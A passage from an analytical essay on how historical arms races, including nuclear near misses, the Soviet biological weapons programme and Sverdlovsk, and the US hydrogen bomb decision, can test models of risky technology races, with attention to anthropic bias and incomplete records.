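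Thomas supports this with a thought experiment about a Martian who studies Earth's history and would have existed whatever happened there. The Martian can obviously treat Earth's survival as evidence that eruptions are rare or mild. A human who knows how deadly eruptions are has the same evidence about them, and additionally knows only "I am the human". Thomas sees no reason for that fact to change anyone's estimate of the risk.

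The comparison with ordinary survivorship bias can mislead. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none of them died young is no evidence for the diet. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence. The calculation above suggests that the record of a surviving species is more like the second group.

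Crisford (2022) had already argued in *Against Anthropic Shadow* that the simple estimate is probably acceptable. The debate continued after Rose (2024) posted *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* to the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter, Trammell, gave an example in which the annual risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/10 and the world lasts at most two years. Someone alive in the second year should lower the probability they give the higher risk from 50% to about 36%. The two best-known theories of how to reason from one's own existence agree on this number.

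Lukas Finnveden replied that they disagree if there are two planets. The self-sampling assumption, under which people reason as if they were picked at random from all observers who exist, then gives about 38.5%. Trammell traced the difference to another puzzle, the doomsday argument, in which people expect to find themselves in worlds with fewer observers. Finnveden found this persuasive, but still thought that a real anthropic shadow would probably appear if people compared themselves only with others at the same stage of a young civilisation's history. Trammell agreed, but knew of nobody who had argued for reasoning that way.

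Another commenter, Will Howard, worried that survivors would make bad decisions. In his example, players draw balls from a jar, and a red ball eliminates them. Everyone still playing has seen no red balls, so they will all think their jar is safe. Howard later withdrew the objection, and a calculation shows why it fails. Suppose half the jars contain 20% red balls and half contain 5%. After ten draws, 11% of the players with dangerous jars remain, compared with 60% of those with safer jars. The survivors are right to be reassured, because about 85% of them have a safer jar and their average risk on the next draw is about 7%, down from 12.5% at the start.

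Thomas's reply is convincing on the point relevant here, although he expects some of his assumptions about self-knowledge to be controversial. A race that could have killed everyone is subject to the same statistical limit as any other, so five such races that ended safely are compatible with a risk of up to 45% in each. The anthropic shadow is still a useful warning against double counting. If a catastrophe would have left nobody alive, humanity's survival and the absence of such a catastrophe from the archives are the same piece of evidence.

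### Catastrophes that leave witnesses

Even if Thomas's reply is wrong, the effect is large only when a catastrophe would probably have killed everyone. The table applies the formula from *Anthropic Shadow* to a true risk of 20%.

| Chance that a catastrophe kills all observers (Q) | Risk that survivors would infer | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1 (no error) |
| 0.1 | 18.4% | 1.1 |
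| 0.5 | 11.1% | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 2.4% | 8.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.25% | 80 |

Igniting the atmosphere would have belonged at the bottom of this table, with Q close to 1, but most other dangers in past races belong near the top. Thousands of people lived through Castle Bravo and could describe it. Nuclear war would have been far worse, but it probably would not have ended humanity. Lewis and colleagues cite research suggesting that smoke from even a limited nuclear war could put up to two billion people at risk of starvation, which would still leave billions alive. Such a war might have destroyed many of the archives, but the survivors would have known it had happened.

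The absence of nuclear war can therefore be treated as ordinary evidence, with little or no anthropic correction. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war for 42 years, from 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power, until its collapse in 1991. At the 95% confidence level, this record is compatible with a risk of up to about 7% a year. Much of the risk was almost certainly concentrated in a few weeks, such as those of the Cuban missile crisis.

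### Do near misses fill the gap?

Near misses are more common than catastrophes and leave witnesses, so they seem to offer a larger sample. Lewis and colleagues, writing for the London policy institute Chatham House, describe 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which they believe somebody nearly used nuclear weapons. They conclude that the world has been lucky and that the risk is higher than most people thought.

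None of the 13 incidents led to a nuclear explosion. If they were independent and equally dangerous, the 95% upper limit on the chance that each would end in one is about 21%. If there were 20 incidents, that limit falls to about 14%. But the upper limit on the total risk, the chance that at least one incident would end in an explosion, is 95% either way, because a longer list only divides the same total among more incidents. To learn more about the total, researchers have to judge separately how close each incident came to disaster.

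#### How near was each miss?

The Soviet submarine B-59 shows how hard this question is to answer. In October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force it to the surface near Cuba, but nobody had told the crew that these were only signals. According to a fellow officer's recollections, published 40 years later, Captain Valentin Savitsky wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer, persuaded him to wait for orders from Moscow. Three senior officers had to agree to a launch from B-59, while the captain and the political officer could authorise one together on the squadron's other three submarines.

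One reading of the B-59 incident is that avoiding catastrophe depended on one level-headed man. Another is that the Soviet navy's requirement for a third officer's consent on B-59 worked. The details support both readings, since the other submarines lacked this safeguard. The captain of B-130 also ordered his crew to ready torpedoes, but mainly because he feared that the political officer would report him for reluctance. Someone who saw only the order would have counted it as a near miss, though the captain may never have intended to fire.

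On the worst day of the same crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and two fighters carrying nuclear missiles took off to escort it home. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which Lewis and colleagues quote, the political scientist Scott Sagan writes that the only remaining control on the weapons was the individual pilots' discipline. That discipline held, but it is much weaker protection than a lock that only the president could open.

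The false alarm of September 1983 raises the same problem. Soviet early-warning equipment reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be false. How near this came to war depends on what his superiors would have done if he had believed it. If Petrov, the general staff and the Soviet leader each independently had a 50% chance of believing the warning, and all three had to believe it before anyone would retaliate, the chance of retaliation was 12.5%. If Petrov had a 50% chance of believing it, but the general staff and the leader would each have accepted the report passed up to them 90% of the time, the chance was about 40%. Petrov's decision does not show which estimate is right.

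Whether a near miss shows that the safeguards failed depends partly on what the procedures required. Lewis and colleagues say that individuals often prevented disaster by disobeying protocol. In those cases the official safeguards had failed, and luck or good character made up for them. But if the protocol required a person to question the warning, the system was at least partly working. Repeated failures are also informative. In November 1979, staff at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, mistook a training tape for a real attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm there. Nobody launched a weapon either time, but two alarms with different causes in seven months suggest that fixing one fault did not make the system reliable.

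#### Uncertain counts and uneven reports

Researchers disagree on the number of near misses. Lewis and Aghlani (2016), in *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons*, list one fewer than the earlier Chatham House study, which they also helped to write. That study cites a 1998 list of 20 "mishaps". The count also depends on how a near miss is defined. Lewis and colleagues exclude the 1961 Berlin crisis because they attribute it to deliberate hedging rather than misperception or miscalculation.

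Specialists can disagree even about a well-known episode. During the Cuban missile crisis, Sir Kenneth Cross put Britain's nuclear bombers on a higher state of alert. Sagan sees this as a conflict between a commander's interest in readiness and civilian leaders' interest in safety. Ian Madelin, a former head of the Ministry of Defence's historical branch for the air force, considered the steps quite appropriate. Crews remember spending a few hours at five minutes' readiness, while the official account gives 15 minutes.

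The list also depends on which governments disclose incidents. It contains none from China, France or North Korea. Lewis and colleagues warn that the United States and Britain may look worse than other countries because they release more information. Aghlani, in an article also called *Too Close for Comfort*, thinks that secrecy probably conceals further cases. A comparison between an open country and a secretive one could therefore reflect little except how much each discloses.

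The incidents are not independent either. Four of the 13 happened in October and November 1962, and two more happened within about six weeks of each other in 1983. The Chatham House list is also hard to use as a test of contest models, because it covers situations in which somebody might have used a finished weapon and deliberately leaves out accidents with weapons. Like the studies of arms races and war, it therefore does not measure how much care competitors take during development.

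### Levels and directions

The absence of past catastrophes makes it hard to estimate the level of risk. It is much less of a problem for predictions about which way conduct changes, even if the anthropic shadow is as strong as its defenders believe.

Suppose 100 worlds each have a close race, and another 100 each have a race with a wide capability gap. Competitors are reckless in 60 of the close races and 30 of the others. Everyone dies in half of the reckless races and 10% of the careful ones, so only the surviving worlds have historians to study what happened.

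| | Close races | Races with a wide gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless races that leave survivors | 30 of 60 | 15 of 30 |
| Careful races that leave survivors | 36 of 40 | 63 of 70 |
| Share of surviving races that were reckless | 45% | 19% |

Historians in these worlds would underestimate how common recklessness was, but they would still find more of it in close races. This holds for any numbers, as long as how deadly a race is depends only on whether it is reckless or careful, not on how close it is.

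If that condition fails, the direction can reverse. Suppose recklessness kills everyone 90% of the time in close races but half the time in the others. Only six of the 60 reckless close races would leave survivors, and the reckless share among surviving close races would fall to 14%, below the 19% for races with a wide gap. The reversal requires a danger that nearly always kills everyone and whose deadliness depends heavily on the gap, and few of the dangers in past races fit that description.

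Similarly, incomplete counts of near misses can still be compared over time if the share recorded stays the same. If an air force always recorded one incident in five, a rise from 10 incidents to 20 would appear in its files as a rise from two to four. The comparison fails if the reporting rules changed. A government alarmed by its rival might start requiring officers to report every fault, and the number of recorded near misses could then double even as its crews became more careful.

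## What can be learned when the records are secret?

Germs can cross borders, so an accident with a biological weapon comes closer to a shared catastrophe than most accidents in past weapons programmes. The Soviet Union ran the world's largest biological weapons programme and denied for decades that it existed. Emery-Xu and colleagues use it as an example of a race in which capabilities were private. It was a race only if Soviet leaders believed they had a rival, and the files that could show whether they did are still closed.

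### An American halt and a Soviet expansion

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. The Americans destroyed their stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the factories. Britain had proposed an international ban. As Leitenberg (2014) describes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. The two governments removed Britain's proposed on-site inspections and ban on research. They signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

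According to Leitenberg, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Its scientists were to use genetic engineering to make germs deadlier, hardier and resistant to antibiotics. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, including plants that could begin producing thousands of tons of germs within a year of receiving an order.

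Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a long history of the programme with Leitenberg, is less sure about the date. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) places the decision between 1969 and 1971. Nixon announced the American halt within that period, in November 1969. Soviet leaders can't have been reacting to the halt if they decided before then, but if they decided at the end of 1971, they had had two years to watch the Americans. Zilinskas and Leitenberg even differ on when the programme's first defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, left for Britain. Zilinskas says March 1989 and Leitenberg says late October.

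The programme also long predated any American rival. It began in 1928, when, according to Leitenberg, no other country had one. By the late 1960s it was making so little progress that, one of its scientists later claimed, the military command considered closing it. These facts do not fit well with a simple story in which the two sides raced until one dropped out.

### What did Soviet officials think the Americans were doing?

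Competitors in the models respond to what they believe about their rivals, so historians need the intelligence each side had at the time, and can't substitute what later turned out to be true. The Americans had in fact stopped their programme. If Soviet leaders believed this, they were not racing the United States, but if they didn't, they may have been racing a programme that no longer existed.

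American agencies gave Soviet officials reason to doubt Nixon's announcement that the United States would end its offensive programme. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After the announcement, they also used a double agent to report that the offensive programme was secretly continuing. Leitenberg writes that the National Security Council and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and that the messages stopped by the middle of the year. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), Garthoff asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

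It is hard to say how much damage the messages did. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history as suggesting that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax programme. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from his interviews with former officials and scientists that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. These claims are compatible, since a government that had decided to cheat for other reasons could still have made more anthrax because it thought its enemy was doing so.

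Leitenberg also points out that Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992 never mention the American deception. This is very weak evidence that the deception did not influence the expansion. Suppose that officials writing at least 15 years later would have mentioned it 10% of the time if it had influenced the expansion, and 2% of the time if it had not. The likelihood ratio for their silence is then 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92, which lowers a 50% probability of influence only to 48%.

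Other evidence also suggests distrust. In August 1972, the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they all had to attend briefings where the KGB, the security service, said the United States was still developing biological weapons. Some thought the briefings were crude propaganda. Zilinskas believes that senior intelligence officers had access to the raw reports and knew the truth but did not necessarily pass it on, though this is his inference and he has no file that confirms it.

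Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Soviet biologists cited the possibility that the United States would catch up as a reason to favour performance over safety. Given the briefings, this is reasonable evidence of what the scientists believed. It is much weaker evidence about the leaders who approved the expansion, because the scientists took no part in that decision.

The Soviet Union's main rival may have been China rather than the United States. When Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked weapons scientists where the military planned to use the germs, many answered China, which had fought border battles with the Soviet Union in 1969. Leitenberg notes that Soviet aircraft carrying biological weapons could have reached Alaska but no other part of the continental United States. If the General Staff wanted the weapons for a war with China, the American halt did little to weaken its reason for having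 them.

### What each source can establish

Most of what outsiders know comes from people who worked for Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that developed weapons. They can describe their laboratories, their experiments and what their superiors told them. But Zilinskas points out that they knew much less about the larger and more important part of the programme, which the Ministry of Defence ran. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership made its decisions.

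Pasechnik traced the expansion to a memorandum that the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov sent to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971, urging it to apply modern biotechnology to weapons. Pasechnik never read the memorandum. Friends at the Academy of Sciences told him what was in it, so historians know one of the programme's most important documents only at second or third hand.

The best-known insider account is *Biohazard*, by Ken Alibek, a former Biopreparat manager. Alibek argues that the danger of a biological attack has grown since the Soviet collapse and that Western scientists underestimate what such weapons can do. This gives him a reason to emphasise the programme's successes, so claims about its achievements need support from other witnesses. Leitenberg, for example, found no evidence for published reports that the Soviet Union had biological warheads for intercontinental missiles.

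Written records are better for the programme's last years. Vitaly Katayev worked in the Central Committee's defence industry department and later on Mikhail Gorbachev's staff. According to the Online Archive of California's *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers*, his collection includes diaries from 1974 onwards and material on the elimination of biological weapons. Hoffman (2010) introduces other internal documents from the final years of the Cold War in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. According to History News Network's 2010 piece of the same title, they record Soviet leaders debating the cover-up while Britain and the United States were protesting.

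Leitenberg says that Politburo documents prove Gorbachev knew about the programme when he denied its existence to George Bush and Margaret Thatcher. This is strong evidence of what a leader knew. But Katayev's diaries begin about three years after the expansion, and Zilinskas thinks Katayev's department had been left out of the decision.

Boris Yeltsin's admission in 1992 that his country had broken a treaty is credible because he had little to gain from it and the United States had to press him to make it. It is therefore better evidence than the denials before and after it, but he did not explain why the programme had expanded.

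| Source | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Defectors and interviewed scientists | What civilian laboratories did and what their staff heard about the United States | Why the leadership approved the expansion, and much of the military's work |
| Katayev's papers and other party documents from the last years | What leaders knew and concealed in the 1980s and early 1990s | What their predecessors believed around 1970 |
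| Yeltsin's admission | That the programme existed and continued until 1992 | Its motives, or whether all the work stopped afterwards |
| American files | That the United States halted its programme, and what false reports it sent | Whether anyone in Moscow believed those reports |

### Sverdlovsk

Errors have entered the historical record of even the best-documented accident in the programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that a Soviet laboratory caused an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in April 1982, killing more than 100 people. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) dates the outbreak to April and May 1979 and identifies 66 deaths.

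The KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records, so Meselson and colleagues had to rebuild the list of victims. They started with 68 names that the Russian government had compiled from KGB records to compensate families. They compared these with gravestones, pathologists' notes and surviving hospital lists, and interviewed relatives. They then removed three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added an unidentified man from the autopsy notes.

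Comparing the lists also gives an idea of how many deaths are missing. Pathologists had kept notes on 42 people who died of anthrax, and 41 of them were on the government's list. If the autopsies were a fair sample of all the deaths, the list was about 98% complete, so the total was about

68 × 42/41 ≈ 70

The hospital lists include 48 people who died, 46 of whom were also on the government's list. The same calculation gives 71 deaths. Removing the misdiagnosed cases would lower both figures slightly.

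This method fails if somebody kept the same deaths out of every list. That is most likely to have happened at Compound 19, the military site from which the anthrax escaped. Meselson and colleagues interviewed none of the roughly 5,000 people who lived there. Five residents appear on the government's list. At a ceramics factory downwind, between 1% and 2% of the workers fell ill. If 2% of the people in Compound 19 had died, there would have been 100 deaths there instead of five, and 161 in total.

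A cautious historian could therefore say that at least 66 people died and that the overlapping lists suggest a total not much higher. Even a very pessimistic assumption gives only about 160. A total above 100 is within these bounds, but the evidence for it is poor. According to The National Interest's *Forget Coronavirus for a Sec*, Alibek said somebody had told him the number was closer to 105.

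The date is wrong. Most of the victims lived or worked in a strip about four kilometres long that ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Five others were army reservists who lived and worked elsewhere but had attended classes beside the compound, starting on Monday 2 April 1979. Weather data from the local airport show that the wind blew along the strip throughout that day, but not on any other day between the start of the classes and the first recorded illness. Anthrax also killed livestock in six villages further along the same line, one of them 50 kilometres away. The KGB could confiscate hospital files but not every copy of the weather data, because an archive in Colorado held one.

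Misdating the accident by three years could reverse the result of a historical test. Relations between the superpowers became much worse after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. A historian who dated the accident to 1982 instead of 1979 might take it as evidence that greater hostility had made the Soviet programme careless, although the accident happened before the invasion.

Sverdlovsk is also weaker evidence for a race than it first appears. Zilinskas describes the site as a factory for mass-producing germs, so the accident happened while workers were making an existing weapon, not while scientists were rushing to invent a new one. All the known victims were Soviet. Meselson and colleagues show that anthrax escaped, but not which precaution failed or whether anyone had skipped it to save time. Military officials at the site said they had been developing a vaccine and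 knew of no escape.

It is risky to infer much from witnesses who saw nothing. The National Security Archive reports that Meselson initially doubted the American explanation of the outbreak, partly because an American professor then living in Sverdlovsk had not noticed anything unusual. In a city of 1.2 million people, the professor could easily have missed an outbreak that killed about 70.

### Why missing records mislead

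Officials hide files because of what is in them, so the files that historians can read are not a fair sample of the archive. Statisticians call the hidden records "missing not at random." If a fire destroyed every fifth file instead, historians would have less evidence, but the remaining files would still be a fair sample.

Suppose that two weapons programmes each have 10 accidents, but one government discloses eight and the other discloses two. The first programme then looks more dangerous in the public record, although both were equally dangerous. More research in the public record would not correct this, because the undisclosed accidents aren't in it.

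For tests of contest models, the bias can be worse, because the rivalry that is supposed to cause accidents also gives governments a reason to hide them. Suppose a programme has 10 accidents in a quiet decade and the government discloses half. In the next decade, competition from a new rival doubles the number of accidents to 20, but the government discloses only a fifth. Recorded accidents fall from five to four, and a historian could wrongly conclude that competition made the programme slightly safer.

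Another kind of selection affects which Soviet accidents outsiders know about. In 1937, the deputy director of a Soviet institute unknowingly infected himself with plague while working on a vaccine, then travelled to Moscow and infected two others. In the early 1970s, smallpox from an open-air weapons test reached a research ship in the Aral Sea, and an infected scientist carried it to the ship's home port. At Sverdlovsk, the wind carried anthrax over the city. In all three cases the disease reached people outside the programme. An accident that killed only laboratory staff would have been much easier to hide, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often accidents happened.

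Even frank interviews can have gaps of this kind. Between 1990 and 1993, John Hines and colleagues interviewed former Soviet planners and analysts about military strategy and published the results in two volumes. Zilinskas reports that the words "biology" and "biological" appear nowhere in them. He thinks most of the interviewees knew nothing about the biological weapons programme, which was classified more highly than even the nuclear one because the treaty was about to make it illegal. If he is right, the omission doesn't show that the Soviet military had no interest in such weapons.

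Historians can still set bounds on the number of accidents. In the example of the two programmes, suppose they can establish that the first government disclosed at least 80% of its accidents and the second at least 20%. The first programme then had between 8 and 10 accidents, and the second between 2 and 10. Because these ranges overlap, historians cannot tell which programme had fewer accidents. If new evidence proved that the second government had disclosed at least half, its range would shrink to between 2 and 4, and they could conclude that the second programme had fewer. Finding out how a government decided what to disclose may therefore be more useful than finding one more accident.

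### Did American restraint fail?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a threat to resume racing can sustain mutual restraint. That restraint appears at first to have failed around 1970, when one side stopped and the other expanded.

The United States does not seem to have ended its offensive biological weapons programme on the condition that the Soviet Union would too. Between May 1990 and July 1991, after the Soviet scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected, American and British officials pressed the Soviet leadership to close its programme on as many as 15 occasions. They had strong evidence of cheating, yet the United States did not restart its own programme. Zilinskas quotes the American view that biological warfare "lacked military usefulness". The United States also had nuclear weapons, so it lost little by giving up biological ones. Its decision therefore differs from that of two rivals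 who hold back because they both fear a catastrophe.

The models also assume that competitors can learn of each other's restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, news that a rival has stopped may arrive late, but it is true. In this case, one part of the American government was destroying its weapons while another was telling Soviet intelligence that the work continued. The convention had no inspections that could have shown which was true. If Soviet leaders believed the false reports, the case cannot show how they would have responded had they known of the American restraint.

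If the Soviets did not believe the reports, the case is harder to reconcile with the idea of mutual restraint, because they expanded their programme after seeing their rival give up. They may have wanted a weapon that nobody else had, or leading scientists may have used a military project to get money for biology. Zilinskas repeats a remark attributed to Ovchinnikov that the Central Committee would give nothing for 10 new drugs but full support for one weapon. He admits that the quotation may be apocryphal, but says that nearly all former weapons scientists considered Ovchinnikov the most influential advocate of the expansion.

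The case shows that a public, unilateral halt is not always enough to make a rival stop. Nobody tried a halt with inspections, so we can't tell from this case whether one would have worked.

### A short period of access

Researchers had their best opportunity in the early 1990s. Meselson had been asking since before 1986 to take independent scientists to Sverdlovsk, and his team carried out its study there in 1992 and 1993. In September 1992, Russia promised Britain and the United States access to its military biological facilities. Leitenberg writes that Russian negotiators then obstructed the talks until they ended in 1996, and that the three main military laboratories were still closed in 2014.

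Testimony also became less reliable. According to CISSM's *Russian disinformation related to biological weapons, 1998-2021* (2021), senior Russian officers began reviving old Soviet accusations against the United States in 1998. One was Valentin Yevstigneev, who had headed the directorate responsible for the Soviet programme. Officials like him are among the best-informed witnesses, but they also have strong reasons to mislead.

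The American record is far more open, but uneven. Zilinskas says that most of the documents explaining Nixon's decision are available to the public. But under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the start unless the government decides to release it. Open files can also mislead. Even the National Security Council did not know about the false messages to Moscow until early 1971, so a historian who read only its papers from 1970 would think that the United States had sent the Soviet Union one clear signal.

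Some of the missing Soviet documents are known to exist. Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst, learned of a top-secret decree of 17 August 1967 that reviewed evidence of a large American chemical and biological programme and called for Soviet preparations in response. He could not get the decree, but he found a reference to it in the index of the Central Committee's closed files. The decree's text might show how seriously the Soviet leadership took the American programme while it was still running.

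### Which document would change the verdict?

Historians who set out beforehand what would change their minds about the Soviet expansion might draw up a list like this one.

| Document | Evidence that fear of an American programme mattered | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal intelligence assessments from 1970 and 1971 | Analysts thought the Americans had moved the work to secret laboratories | Analysts reported that the Americans had stopped |
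| Ovchinnikov's memorandum | He asked for weapons to match a particular American project | He mainly wanted money for biology |
| War plans for biological weapons | Planners chose targets in the United States or Western Europe | Planners mainly had China in mind |
| Safety reviews at Sverdlovsk before April 1979 | Managers refused a precaution because it would let the Americans get ahead | Managers refused it to save money, or nobody proposed it |

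The intelligence assessments would be more useful evidence than the decree that ordered the expansion. Zilinskas says that Soviet military intelligence often gave the General Staff vastly exaggerated figures about American forces, which helped secure money for weapons. A decree would therefore probably mention an American threat whether or not its authors believed in one. If such a reference would appear 95% of the time when fear drove the decision and 80% when it did not, finding it would raise a 50% probability that fear drove the decision to only 54%.

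Analysts writing for their own superiors had less reason to exaggerate. Suppose there was a 70% chance that they would conclude the American programme had continued if fear drove the expansion, and a 20% chance if it did not. If we initially put the probability that fear drove the expansion at 50%, finding that conclusion in their files would raise it to 78%, while finding the opposite conclusion would lower it to 27%.

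## Do the models fail if divided bureaucracies made the decisions?

Zilinskas observed that Soviet military intelligence exaggerated American strength, and that the exaggeration brought in money for weapons. This is a problem for contest models in general because they treat each state as a unitary actor. If the people who estimate the threat also profit from it, a state may race for reasons that have little to do with its rival.

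### Three accounts of what a government does

*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) sets out three ways of explaining a government action and applies each to the American blockade of Cuba in 1962.

In the rational-actor account, a government behaves like one person who has goals, compares the options and picks the best. Contest models make the same assumption. They predict that a government will change its programme when its rival does, for example that the leader in a race will become less careful as the follower catches up.

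In the organisational account, a government is a collection of large organisations that follow standard procedures, so this year's weapons programme is mostly last year's with a small increase, and a laboratory applies whatever safety checks it already has. News about the rival affects decisions only if some organisation has a routine for collecting and acting on it.

In the bargaining account, officials want different things, and their struggle determines what the government does. The National War College's *Theories and Models of Decision Making* says officials "stand where they sit", meaning that they take positions that suit their posts. A programme may change because a new official arrives or a different committee takes over the decision, even if the rival has done nothing.

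Allison's account of the Cuban missile crisis remains in dispute. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Barton Bernstein reviewed the 1999 edition of the book that grew out of the paper. He accepts that the book has been influential but contends that the new edition fails to explain the crisis and leaves some of the original conceptual problems unresolved. The three accounts are still useful for technology races because they predict different things.

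### From the Soviet bomb to Truman's order

The American decision to develop the hydrogen bomb is a good case for comparing them because many of the people involved left papers. The "Super", as they called it, would use an atomic bomb to ignite a much larger fusion explosion. Some government advisers feared a shared catastrophe, in which the radioactivity from a few such bombs could affect the whole world.

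Before the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb, the Americans were in no hurry to build a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports Edward Teller's recollection that only three senior physicists worked on it between 1947 and 1949, for a combined total of about 11 months. On 23 August 1949, Teller put the Super last on a list of subjects for a meeting at Los Alamos. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb later that month, and an American aircraft picked up debris from the test in September.

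On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), called for an effort on the scale of the wartime bomb project. The Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez started their own campaign, telling Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, that the Soviets might already be ahead. Teller wrote to colleagues that the American position would be "hopeless" if the Soviets demonstrated a Super first.

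The AEC asked its scientific advisers for their opinion. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. All eight members present nevertheless opposed an all-out programme. Six wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted renunciation to depend on the Soviet response and suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge.

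On 9 November the commissioners split three to two against the weapon. Two weeks later the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, told the government that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the Super if the United States did not. President Truman gave the question to a committee of three: David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, who opposed the weapon; Louis Johnson, the defence secretary, who favoured it; and Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, who held the deciding vote. The committee met only twice. On 31 January 1950 its members recommended going ahead, Lilienthal reluctantly, and Truman agreed in a seven-minute meeting.

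Truman's announcement said only that the Atomic Energy Commission would "continue" its work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. According to The New York Review of Books, he removed any doubt in early March by secretly ordering an all-out effort.

### What one decision-maker would explain

The timing fits the rational-actor account well. The rival's capabilities had changed, and the hydrogen bomb, or Super, which almost nobody had been thinking about, became the main subject of American nuclear policy within about six weeks. Teller had wanted the Super since 1942, and McMahon's committee had often pressed for larger weapons programmes, but neither had got a serious effort under way before the Soviet test.

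The advisers are harder to fit in. They had supported slow work on the Super since 1947, but after the Soviet test most of them turned against it completely. The same event pushed Lawrence and Oppenheimer in opposite directions, partly because Strauss and McMahon were now demanding a crash programme rather than the slow work the advisers had supported. James Conant, the president of Harvard and the most determined opponent, also feared that the Super would become a substitute for the larger conventional forces he wanted in Europe.

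The two sides also did not mainly disagree about the rival. Around the time of the AEC's vote, Strauss wrote three questions for his fellow commissioner Henry Smyth, who answered them on the same page. Smyth answered yes when asked whether the Soviets could build a Super and whether they might try. When asked whether the United States could then do without one, he wrote, "I don't know." In the terms of the basic race, the two men could have agreed about the capability gap and still differed about enmity, which includes how bad it would be to come second.

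Politicians and advisers disagreed about how many atomic bombs a Super was worth. A Super with 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb would destroy only about 100 times the area, since area grows as the two-thirds power of energy. Lee DuBridge, a member of the General Advisory Committee, estimated that about 30 atomic bombs could do as much damage to any realistic target. He also estimated that each Super would use material and reactor time that could have produced eight atomic bombs. McMahon told Truman that one Super might scorch as large an area as 143 atomic bombs. Nobody in Washington acted on an average of these figures, but a modeller who wants a single value for the prize has to either average them or choose one.

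The unitary account also leaves out who had the right to decide. In a report reprinted in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners told Truman that they ordinarily took full responsibility for decisions on new types of weapon, after consulting the Department of Defense. If they had done so this time, their three-to-two vote against the Super would have stopped it, at least until Congress or the president intervened. Instead, a committee of three took up the question and came out in favor. Galison and Bernstein consider Truman's decision "virtually inevitable" given his own inclinations, his concern about Congress and the public, and his respect for Acheson's judgement. If so, the choice of committee affected how the decision was reached more than what was decided.

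Young and Schilling (2019), in *Super Bomb*, trace the conflict to the separate interests of the AEC, Los Alamos, the Pentagon, the State Department, Congress and the White House. They say it was in many ways a proxy battle over strategic bombing and the role of the Strategic Air Command, which flew the bombers. This explains why the military leadership and Conant cared so much about a weapon whose advantages nobody had worked out in detail. Robert LeBaron, the official who linked the Pentagon to the AEC, admitted that military analysts had not thought deeply about how they would use it.

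But officials' posts did not always determine their views. The five commissioners held the same post and split three to two. George Kennan and Paul Nitze, the outgoing and incoming heads of the State Department's planning staff, gave Acheson opposite advice. A historian who knew only the officials' posts could have predicted the Joint Chiefs' position but neither of these disagreements.

| Step | What a unitary-actor model explains | What it misses |
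|---|---|---|
| The Super becomes urgent in autumn 1949 | A rival that was closer than expected gives the leader a reason to hurry | Why a few scientists and a senator, and no government department, led the campaign |
| The scientific advisers oppose it | Little, unless coming second would have cost almost nothing | Moral objections, and the fight over conventional forces |
| Officials claim that the Soviets may be ahead | Why such a belief would speed up the programme | That the claim came from people who already wanted the weapon |
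| The AEC votes against, and Truman's committee recommends it | The final direction | How much depended on who took part in the decision |
| Truman announces only that work will "continue" | Little | Secrecy, and pressure from Congress |

### What waiting would have cost

To examine whether the United States would have lost anything by waiting, the physicist York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, compares what happened with two imaginary histories in which the Americans forgo the Super in 1950 and the Soviets ignore their example.

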